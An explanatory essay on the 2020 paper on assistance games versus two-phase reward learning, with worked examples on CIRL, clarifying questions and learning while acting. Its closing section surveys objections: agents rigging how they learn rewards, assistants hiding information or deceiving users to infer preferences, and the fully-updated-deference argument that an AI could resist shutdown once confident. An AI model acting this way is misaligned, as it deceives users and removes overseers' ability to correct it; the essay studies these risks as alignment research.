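# Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning: The 2020 Case Against Learning a Reward First and Acting on It Afterwards

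## Two ways to learn what a person wants

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and nine co-authors, most of them at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that an AI system should use a single policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, both to learn what a person wants and to act on it. They contrasted this design with a more familiar one, in which a system first finishes a model of the person's wishes and then optimizes for that model.

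Both designs address the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and someone has to supply the reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by how well they serve what the person wants. Hand-written rules easily go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah said the problem arises because a reward function specifies the right behavior for every possible circumstance, and no designer has thought through all of them. Researchers therefore try to have systems learn the reward function from people.

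### Learning the reward first

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse of planning, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the 2016 paper, explained on the podcast AXRP. Planning takes a reward function and produces behavior, while IRL takes observed behavior and looks for the reward function it optimizes. This requires an assumption about how a person's wants lead to actions, usually that the person acts optimally or close to it. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behavior. Some algorithms pick one by a rule of thumb. Others keep a probability for each candidate and assume a noisy expert, whose chance of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value, so large mistakes are much rarer than small ones.

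Learning from demonstrations requires a person who can do the task, while learning from comparisons only requires one who can watch two clips of the system's behavior and say which is better. An algorithm then fits a reward function that gives the preferred clips higher scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of training chatbots, applies the same idea to text. People rate or rank responses, a reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

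Two-phase reward learning is the simpler approach. As Shah described it on TalkRL, one system interacts with the person and forms a guess about the reward function, which may be a probability distribution over reward functions. A second system then acts to maximize expected reward under that guess and learns nothing further about the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant that will get no more evidence does best by maximizing the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by their probability. If it thinks a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, it treats each as worth half as much as a drink it knows the person wants, and has no reason to leave the choice open.

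There were good reasons to keep the two jobs apart. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from DeepMind, separated learning what to achieve (the "What?") from learning how to achieve it (the "How?"). An engineer who understands the learned reward function knows what the system is optimizing for, and can tell a bad objective from a bad policy. The person need not judge every step of training, which matters when a system takes weeks of play to learn one Atari game. Engineers can switch to a more capable learning algorithm and keep the same reward model. The person only has to judge outcomes, without working out which earlier moves led to them. This last advantage depends on Leike and colleagues' stated assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

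The 2018 scheme, though, trains the reward model and the policy at the same time, with the user in the loop. Shah and his co-authors argue against a design that puts reward learning and acting in separate phases as well as separate modules. Their argument therefore applies to the 2018 scheme only to the extent that the finished policy stops learning about the person once deployed.

### One reward, two players

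The alternative is an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the game with a set of states S, a set of actions Aᴴ for the human and a set Aᴬ for the assistant. A transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) gives the probability of each next state. The true reward parameter θ belongs to a set Θ of possible ones, and it can stand for any information that determines what the person wants. For a programming task, it might be the tests that the code should pass. A prior P(s₁, θ) gives the probability of each combination of first state and reward parameter. The shared reward is R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

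Play begins with a random draw of θ and the first state from the prior, which both players know. The human sees θ and the assistant does not. At every step both see the current state, both act, and each sees what the other did. Together they try to maximize the expected discounted return:

J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

Only the human knows θ, so the human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), can depend on it, while the assistant's policy, πᴬ(aᴬ | h), depends only on the history h of states and actions so far. The history does not include rewards, so the assistant has to maximize a reward that it cannot observe and must infer from the person's behavior.

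Sharing the reward also fixes a problem with plain IRL. A robot that watches someone's morning routine may learn that coffee is worth having and, if it adopts the reward function as its own, try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot gets reward for coffee only when the person gets it.

The 2020 definition is somewhat broader than the one above. As Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, it allows parts of the world to be hidden from either player, although Shah and his co-authors did not study the consequences.

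### From hidden goals to teaching

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied this idea before it had its current name. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* defined a "hidden-goal" decision problem, in which a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and then takes turns with an assistant that sees the state and the person's actions but not the goal. The person follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. The designer either supplies a model of that policy or lets the assistant estimate it, and Fern and colleagues sped up the estimation by assuming that people are nearly rational. They tested their assistants on human subjects in two game-like environments and on the task of predicting which folder a computer user wanted. The assistants substantially reduced the user's effort in all three settings.

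Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the person as part of the environment. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which makes the person a second player who also chooses a policy. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest base case of an assistance game. The change matters because a person who knows that a machine is watching may behave differently. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way for a robot to learn about coffee, so a person who wanted it to learn would slow down, explain, and show it where the spare beans are. IRL can't account for this teaching because it assumes that every action is an attempt to get the task done.

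Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the point with a toy problem. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If they act as an expert demonstrator, maximizing only the reward of the present move, they make two staples and earn 1.02. The assistant concludes that θ is below 0.5, guesses the middle of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead made one of each, they would earn only 1, but an assistant that expects expert demonstrations would infer that they were nearly indifferent and make 50 of both, worth 50. The person would lose 0.02 on the first move and gain 4.1 from the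 assistant's production, bringing the total to 51.

In the best equilibrium of this game, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas the expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. So expert behavior is not always the best reply, even to an assistant that expects it. In this example, teaching raises the average return over all values of θ only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because it differs from expert demonstration only in that narrow range.

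A second test used a simulated robot on a grid whose reward depended on 3 or 10 features of the terrain. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little beyond where that spot was. An instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the instructive demonstrations beat the expert ones on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ. The "human" in this test was an algorithm, so the result shows that people would have a reason to teach, but not how far real users would act on it.

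### What the 2020 paper took over and what it changed

Shah and his co-authors proposed no new model. On TalkRL, Shah said that the general idea was not new, and that the paper aimed to take the models of Fern and of CIRL and explain why they were attractive compared with other things the field could be doing. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) likewise name those two works among the first mathematical models of AI assistance, and cite the 2020 paper for showing that such an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning.

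The problem to solve did change. CIRL looks for an optimal pair of policies, the best that human and assistant could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step choice for one decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. Their decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players. Since the coordinator does not know θ, it must give the human a rulebook with an action for every possible θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rulebooks. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and the need to assume a rational human. But nobody can program the human half of the pair,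 as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in 2016.

The alternative is to hold the human's policy fixed and find only the assistant's best response. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with showing that this, too, amounts to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker, which they call the assistance POMDP.

First, θ becomes part of the state, which is now the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but not θ, and θ stays fixed during an episode.

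Second, the human's behavior moves into the transition dynamics. The assistant chooses aᴬ, the human's fixed policy supplies aᴴ, and the chance of reaching s′ is the average over everything the human might do:

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴬ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), summed over aᴴ

The reward averages over the human's actions in the same way. For the assistant, the person is now a part of the environment that behaves differently depending on θ.

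Third, what the human does becomes an observation. If b(θ) is the assistant's current probability for θ, then after it sees the action aᴴ in state s, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

The transition rule T drops out because, once both actions are known, the next state gives no further information about θ. The remaining task is to find the assistant policy with the highest expected return. This policy needs to consider only the current state and the belief b.

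Fern and colleagues had already taken these steps with a goal in place of θ, and their earlier conference paper of the same title uses the phrase "assistant POMDP". The 2020 argument is therefore closer to their work than to CIRL in treating the human as fixed, though it keeps CIRL's general reward parameters.

Everything the assistant learns depends on πᴴ, which in practice is a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given θ behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper on these games, treats this dependence as one of their distinctive features, since the same action is evidence of different values of θ under different human policies. In the office supplies example, when a person makes two staples, an assistant that assumes the person is an expert estimates the average θ at 0.25. If it assumes the teaching equilibrium, the estimate is about 0.22, and if it assumes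 a person who makes one of each throughout the middle third of the range, the estimate is 0.17. The assistant makes 90 staples in all three cases, so the differences do no harm in this game, but they could in one with finer choices.

Holding the human's policy πᴴ fixed also explains why the 2020 case relies so little on the teaching result. A person who teaches is one possible πᴴ, and the reduction works equally well for someone who never thinks about the assistant. Shah has described CIRL's algorithm and its results about teaching as examples of what the formalism allows, interesting but not at the core of AI alignment. He has pointed to the 2020 paper as the clearer account of the general benefits.

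Two-phase reward learning is a restricted case of the assistance game. Shah explained on TalkRL, roughly, that assistance becomes reward learning if all communication with the person is confined to a first phase and all action on the person's behalf to a second. An optimal assistant without that restriction could still choose to work in two phases, so it cannot do worse, as the model measures performance. It does better when it can gain from planning around answers it will only get later, asking only the questions that affect its plans, or learning what the person wants while they work together. Its objective doesn't reward learning about θ for its own sake, so it learns when it expects the knowledge to improve what it does next.

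## What joint learning and acting makes possible

The case for assistance starts from the equivalence between reward learning and a restricted assistance game. Shah and his co-authors call this game "two-phase", because all learning comes before any acting, and "communicative", because the person's actions only convey information. Both terms have technical definitions, but Shah said on TalkRL that they mean roughly what one would expect. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) adopted the 2020 definitions and required that the human's choice of action in a communicative game never affect the next state.

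With both restrictions, the assistant can only learn about θ at first and only act on its belief afterwards, like a reward learner followed by a planner. Conversely, any two-phase reward learner is a policy for an assistance game in which the questions come before the work.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office supplies game meets only one of the two conditions. It has a learning phase and a deployment phase, but the staples a person makes while teaching count toward the reward.

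Lifting the two-phase restriction lets an assistant plan around answers it will get later and put off questions until they matter. Lifting the communicative restriction lets it learn from a person who is busy with the task itself. Shah and his co-authors claim these three benefits and, according to the abstract, use simple environments to show desirable qualitative behavior that reward-learning agents cannot produce. These examples establish that the two designs differ, but not how much the difference matters in a realistic task. The comparison also assumes optimal agents. Shah said that he and his co-authors wrote down the mathematics and asked whether the optimal behavior was what people want, leaving aside how to build a system that behaves that way.

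The argument doesn't rule out any training method. Shah separated how engineers train a system from what the system does afterwards, and said that learning from human feedback could produce either an assistant or a system that learns a reward first and then acts on it. A chatbot trained with RLHF that stops halfway through a job to ask a question is, to that extent, behaving as an assistant in Shah's sense.

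### Plans that depend on a later answer

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her. The crust is the same for all three pies, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and add it. This plan combines physical work with a question, and its last step depends on an answer the robot doesn't have when it starts. A two-phase planner can't represent this plan because asking is not among its actions.

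Shah gave no numbers, so these are only illustrative. The three fillings are equally likely. The right one is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1. Making the crust takes two steps, and asking and adding the filling take one step each. Alice gets home after step 2, and dinner is after step 4. The robot could instead bake a plain cake, which takes all four steps and is worth 5 whatever Alice prefers.

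| Plan | Outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, guess the filling | Right one time in three | 3.3 |
| Make the crust, ask, add the filling | Always right, minus the cost of asking | 9 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | One step left for three steps of work, so no dinner | −1 |
| Bake the plain cake | Acceptable in every case | 5 |

A planner that ignores future answers values the cake at 5 and the pie at 3.3, so it starts the cake. The assistant takes those answers into account, which raises the pie's value to 9, so it starts the crust even though a bare crust is worth nothing and it doesn't yet know which pie it is making.

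The two designs make different choices whenever the fallback is worth between 3.3 and 9, so the cake's exact value matters little. Starting the crust can also be the better choice when Alice might be late. If she gets home in time with probability q, and the robot guesses when she doesn't, starting the crust is worth 9q + 3.3(1 − q), which is more than the cake is worth once q is above about 0.29.

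Turner and colleagues worked out a general version of this trade-off. In their model, the person reveals the whole reward function at some random time, and the assistant learns nothing about it before then. If the chance of hearing the answer is p at every step, the assistant's best behavior while it waits is to maximize a substitute reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

Here E[R(s)] is the reward of state s averaged over everything the person might want. V*(s) is the best return the assistant could get from s if it knew the true reward function, and E[V*(s)] is the average of V*(s) over the same possibilities. The assistant also has to discount the future more steeply, by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. As p approaches zero, only the average reward remains, and the assistant behaves like a two-phase planner. A finished crust has an average reward of zero but a high E[V*(s)]. Turner and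 colleagues mention an Uber driver who waits for a passenger near many likely customers, and a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before anyone sits down.

### Why taking turns is not enough

People often suggested a compromise in which the system keeps reward learning and control in separate modules but alternates between them, perhaps ten steps at a time. Shah and his co-authors named this interactive reward learning, and Shah said on TalkRL that they included it in the paper to show why it doesn't work.

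Without the cake, a system with separate learning and control modules would work, but only by luck. The controller would pick a filling at random and start making the crust, which every pie needs. When Alice came home, the learning module would ask which filling she wanted, and the controller would switch to it and earn a reward of 9.

With the cake as an option, the controller can no longer succeed by luck. At step 1 it maximizes expected reward under its current belief, as if it would never learn more, so it starts the cake. When Alice walks in, two steps remain, and a pie from scratch needs three. The robot can still finish the cake for a reward of 5, but if the schedule forces it to spend a step on a question, it can't finish even the cake by dinner. Switching between the modules more often wouldn't help, because the mistake happens at step 1, when no answer is available.

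This argument depends on the assumptions about the future built into the controller, and other assumptions are possible. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a planning rule called Q_MDP. The rule computes how much effort it would take to reach each of the person's possible goals after a given action. It picks the action with the lowest average effort and repeats the calculation at the next step. In a puzzle with doors, keys and gems, an assistant using this rule kept both likely goals within reach, while one that picked a goal at random and followed the plan for it could make the other unreachable.

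Q_MDP gives the right answer in the pie example. If the robot knew the filling, starting the crust would lead to a pie worth 10 in all three cases, so Q_MDP scores the crust at 10 and the cake at 5. With a separate module that asks Alice about the filling once she gets home, the robot earns 9 without any joint planning.

But Q_MDP gets this result by assuming that all uncertainty about the goal will soon disappear without the robot giving up any reward. If Alice is stuck at work until midnight, the robot still makes the crust, has to guess the filling, and gets an expected reward of 3.3 when it could have had 5. The rule also gives a planner no reason to give up reward to ask a question, since it treats the answer as already on its way. Q_MDP therefore does badly when no answer is coming, and the other controller does badly in the opposite case. To do well in both, a controller has to plan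 with how likely an answer is, when it will come and how much reward it must give up to get it, which is already what Shah and his co-authors propose.

### Questions that change a plan

In active learning, the system chooses its own questions instead of just taking in whatever the person offers. Both designs allow it, and Shah calls the two-phase version active reward learning. The claimed advantage of assistance is that an assistant asks only what is relevant to its plans.

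Shah imagined a household robot that starts by asking when Alice likes to eat dinner, which is sensible. Later it asks what color she would paint her house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three questions are about her reward function. A human helper would skip the last two because the situations probably won't come up, but a reward learner would need the part of the system that predicts what will happen to do the same.

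Some existing methods have this weakness. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the system asks a designer to choose from small sets of reward functions, and it selects the sets whose answers it expects to give the most information about the true reward. This measure doesn't account for how useful the information is. If Alice is equally likely to prefer any of eight paint colors, her answer gives three bits of information, while her choice between an early and a late dinner gives at most one. A robot that maximizes information would therefore ask about the paint first.

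The alternative is to score a question by how much it improves the decision that follows. *Value of Information (2026)* gives the rule in this form:

Net value of q = E[ maxₐ EU(a | b after the answer) ] − maxₐ EU(a | b) − c

EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a under belief b, the outer expectation runs over the possible answers, and c is the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero. Once the crust is ready, asking Alice about the filling is worth 10 − 3.3 − 1, or about 5.7. If the robot is already two steps into the cake, the same question is worth −1, because it's too late to make any pie. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which an answer has no positive information value because it leaves the agent's belief, its permissions and the value of its later actions unchanged.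 The half-made cake shows that changing the belief isn't enough to make an answer useful, since the robot would learn exactly what Alice likes but couldn't use it.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) shows that a two-phase system can perform well with fewer questions if it chooses them better. The method samples reward functions from its current belief and works out a good policy for each. It then finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and asks the question whose answer would be most informative about that difference. In the paper's introductory example, a robot with four moves collects food on a grid and can ask a person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and an ear of corn. Both of the plausible routes pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple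 and the corn. It needs two questions, while a method that tries to learn the whole reward function needs four. In simulated driving and robot control, the method matched or beat earlier ones with significantly fewer questions.

Such a learner would skip the Martians too, since an event that almost certainly won't happen hardly changes the return of any policy. A two-phase system can therefore achieve relevance, as an assistance game does, but its reward learner must look at the planner's options before the system acts.

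A two-phase system has to ask all its questions before it acts. If Alice had been reachable by phone before step 1, it could have asked about the filling, made the crust and filled the pie in time, scoring the same 9 as the assistant. When every question can be asked first with little penalty, the two designs do equally well. The assistant does better when the person is away at the start, or when many things might matter later. Suppose there are 20 events, each with a 5% chance of happening, and an answer from Alice would be worth 10 in each one that happens. Each question subtracts 1. Asking about all of them in advance subtracts 20 and gains 10 on average, a net loss of 10, so a careful two-phase system would ask nothing and gain nothing. An assistant that asks only when an event occurs asks one question on average and comes out 9 ahead. Shah made the same point about the aliens, saying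 that if the robot finds out they are about to land, it can ask then.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested this kind of question selection on language-model assistants. Their method, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user means. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the burden of asking. On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically on when to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered first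 and let the user object. Ordinary reasoning models didn't get better at this by reasoning longer, and they asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort went up.

These results support the claim about relevant questions, but they come from users simulated by another language model. REVOIR also looks only one exchange ahead, assuming it will act as soon as it has an answer, so the results provide little evidence about longer plans like the one for the pie.

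### Learning from a person at work

The third benefit does not require the robot to ask questions. In Shah's example, a robot starts helping in the kitchen by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is a safe guess about what anyone would want. When it notices the person collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A two-phase system could learn the same thing, but it would have to watch the person bake from start to finish and could help only the next time.

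Suppose the robot thinks that pie, soup and salad are equally likely. Fetching the bowl is worth 2 if the person is making a pie and −1 otherwise, because it clutters the counter. The expected value is zero, so the robot has no reason to fetch it. Then the person takes out the flour, which they would do with probability 0.8 for a pie and 0.1 for either of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a pie rises to 0.8, and the expected value of fetching the bowl rises to 1.4. Shah added that the robot must understand the world and the person's likely wishes well enough to be confident that its help is welcome.

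Researchers have built small systems that work this way. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), a simulated principal and an assistant share a reward of +1 for each object of the right kind they collect and −1 for each wrong one. The assistant has to learn from the principal during the game. When the game included a penalty for moving, the assistant earned more of the joint reward than the principal. But the principal was also a trained agent, so the two may have adapted to each other in ways a person would not.

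The helper in *NOPA (2023)*, a method for home assistants, infers another agent's goal from everything that agent has done so far. It plans how to help, takes the first action, then infers the goal again. At each step it scores its actions by the current goal probabilities. This is close to interactive reward learning with very short turns, and it is enough for the mixing bowl example. To benefit from watching someone work, a system has to keep learning while it acts, but it doesn't have to plan for what it will learn. The third benefit is therefore an argument against ending the learning phase before the work begins, but a much weaker argument against keeping learning and control in separate modules.

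Planning for what it will learn becomes useful again when the assistant's own work affects what the person reveals. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, studied an assistant that suggests changes to a design, such as a piece of code, which the user accepts or rejects. A user may reject a good change because it is too much work to check. In their model, the probability that the user accepts is

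P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ · g(d)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. ΔV is how much better the user would find the new version, d is the size of the change, and g(d) is the effort of checking it. The assistant doesn't know ρ, how strongly that effort puts the user off, or κ, how consistently the user responds to the balance of gain and effort. Very small changes teach it little about ρ because checking them takes almost no effort, and very large ones teach it little because the user would almost certainly refuse.

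Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the effort of checking outgrows the gain as changes get larger, the user will probably reject the change that reveals the most about ρ. In their example, ΔV equals d, g(d) is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The user is as likely to accept as to refuse a change of size 2, but the assistant learns the most about ρ from a change of size slightly above 3, which the user would accept less than one time in five. An assistant that always proposes the change the user is most likely to accept will never propose this one. In simulations where the effort of checking was the main obstacle, a planner that looked two proposals ahead and considered what it would learn from each response did better than planners that looked only one ahead or ignored the effort of checking.

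## Objections about manipulation, error and shutdown

An assistant that chooses its actions partly to learn from them has some control over what it learns, and critics worry that it could abuse that control. They also ask what happens when its assumptions about people are wrong, and whether it would let anyone switch it off. Most of these objections apply to assistance games in general, and some predate the 2020 paper. The paper compares assistance with two-phase reward learning, so an objection weakens its case only if reward learning avoids the same problem.

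### Steering what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while optimizing it. In its main example, a child chooses between banking, which has a reward of 10, and medicine, which has a reward of 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever reward function that parent recommends. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 9 is still more than 1.

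Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent ends up with is, on average, the same whatever policy it follows. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If μ is a possible environment and h is everything the agent has done and seen, this means that

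P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over μ

If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the learning is unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because which parent it asks decides its career whenever the two disagree.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process, as a chess example shows. A coin flip decides which color the agent plays, and the agent normally earns a reward for winning. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier.

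Bayesian inference about a fixed θ escapes this problem, because nothing the assistant does can change θ. For any question a with possible answers o, the average belief after the answer equals the belief before it:

Σ P(o | a) · b(θ | o, a) = b(θ), summed over o

If θ is the career that really suits the child, a mother who says "banker" whatever θ is provides no evidence about it, so there is nothing to gain by asking her. Armstrong and colleagues themselves describe uninfluenceable learning as similar to Bayesian updating.

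An assistant avoids the incentive to manipulate its user only if it uses the same human model to predict answers and to interpret them. Suppose one component predicts that a user under pressure will say yes, while another treats every yes as sincere. The combined system can then gain by applying pressure. Designers also have to settle the learning rule in advance, since Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Two-phase reward learning avoids the problem more simply, because the system doesn't pursue the reward until it has finished learning it. That is an advantage over a badly built assistant, but not over one that does the Bayesian inference correctly.

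### Hiding information from the person

An assistant that can't gain by steering its own beliefs may still gain by controlling what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the person more information. They found three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the person's goals might take such an action.

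The first reason an assistant might hide information from the user is that it knows something it can't say. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, and only the assistant knows which versions work with the rest of the system. Its best move is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. This incentive disappears if the assistant can tell the user which versions work, though explanations take time and users may misunderstand them.

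The second arises because the assistant learns while it acts. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant wants to know whether she generally prefers computers with graphics processors. It can make one of the two appear to have a graphics processor and see which she picks. The assistant is then deceiving her to learn θ, which is worthwhile only if she chooses by immediate preference and has no way to tell the assistant what she wants.

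The third reason is human error. Suppose one of two command options is better by either 1 or 7 points, which are equally likely, and the assistant can show the user a full manual or a short summary that says only which option is better. The user sometimes chooses the wrong option, but less often when the expected difference is larger. After reading the summary, the user always expects a difference of 4 and earns about 3.93 points on average. With the manual, the user makes many more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and the average falls to about 3.86.

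Once two-phase systems stop learning, they have no reason to run the disguised test, but they can still benefit from hiding information for the other two reasons. RLHF can also reward a system for hiding error messages from its raters. In a contrasting example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. The user should not run it without an error log, but with one, the user runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on.

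### Why an uncertain assistant accepts an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced the Off-Switch Game in 2017. In it, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either approve it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the model covers any decision a machine could leave to a person.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI. A robot could book Alice an expensive hotel whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking outright because asking avoids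 a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

A two-phase planner would book the hotel. It has finished learning, so it treats the hotel as worth 10 whatever Alice says, and it values deferring at only 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the off-switch argument favors assistance as long as the assistant is still uncertain.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because the robot mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Deferring is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In the original example, deferring would be worth 18 − 26ε, and the robot would keep asking until ε reached about 31%. So whether the robot defers depends on its prior. Neth argues that specifying the right prior is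 presumably just as hard as specifying the right reward function, which the game was supposed to spare designers from doing.

Neth also questions whether the robot would choose to learn at all. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for the chance that it will update wrongly. It may then be rational for the agent to refuse free information.

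The person may also know less than the assistant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with some code for deleting files. The code is equally likely to be old or new, and so is the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the user knows which system is running. The payoffs are:

| | Old code | New code |
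|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The optimal assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. If it could tell the user which code it had, it could always defer and get a payoff of 2. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

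### What happens when the assistant has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a more basic objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out. The objection predates the 2020 paper and is aimed at any plan to keep an AI under control by making it uncertain about its goal.

Suppose an AI considers three utility functions possible and starts acting on the first. When its programmers try to shut it down, it concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a compromise between those two would score 40, while shutting down and leaving people to themselves would score 60 on whichever is correct. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimize for that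 one. If this would score 100, it is the best option, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Scott Alexander asked Russell and Yudkowsky to debate the argument and published their exchange in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He illustrated the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain only about the color, so once it has learned that by asking people, it kills them and makes the paperclips.

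Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. If the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that was 0.1% different, people would probably still do far better than on their own. Russell saw no problem with the AI staying on to observe if this was guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, he thought, the AI would have reason to ask permission.

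Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximizes the average of the remaining utility functions, which Yudkowsky expects to be far from human values under any learning rule people now know how to write. Even a perfect rule would only make correction unnecessary, without making the AI accept it. Alexander concluded that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

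Ivan Vendrov has argued that the original example is persuasive because it excludes the true utility function from the AI's prior. If the function is included and the AI reasons well, its belief that shutdown would be bad for people is probably right. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano broadly agreed, but said the objection still matters because many researchers expect the prior to be wrong and want an off switch for that reason. Uncertainty about rewards doesn't provide an off switch once the AI has taken in all the evidence, though it could still help for a time if that point is a long way off.

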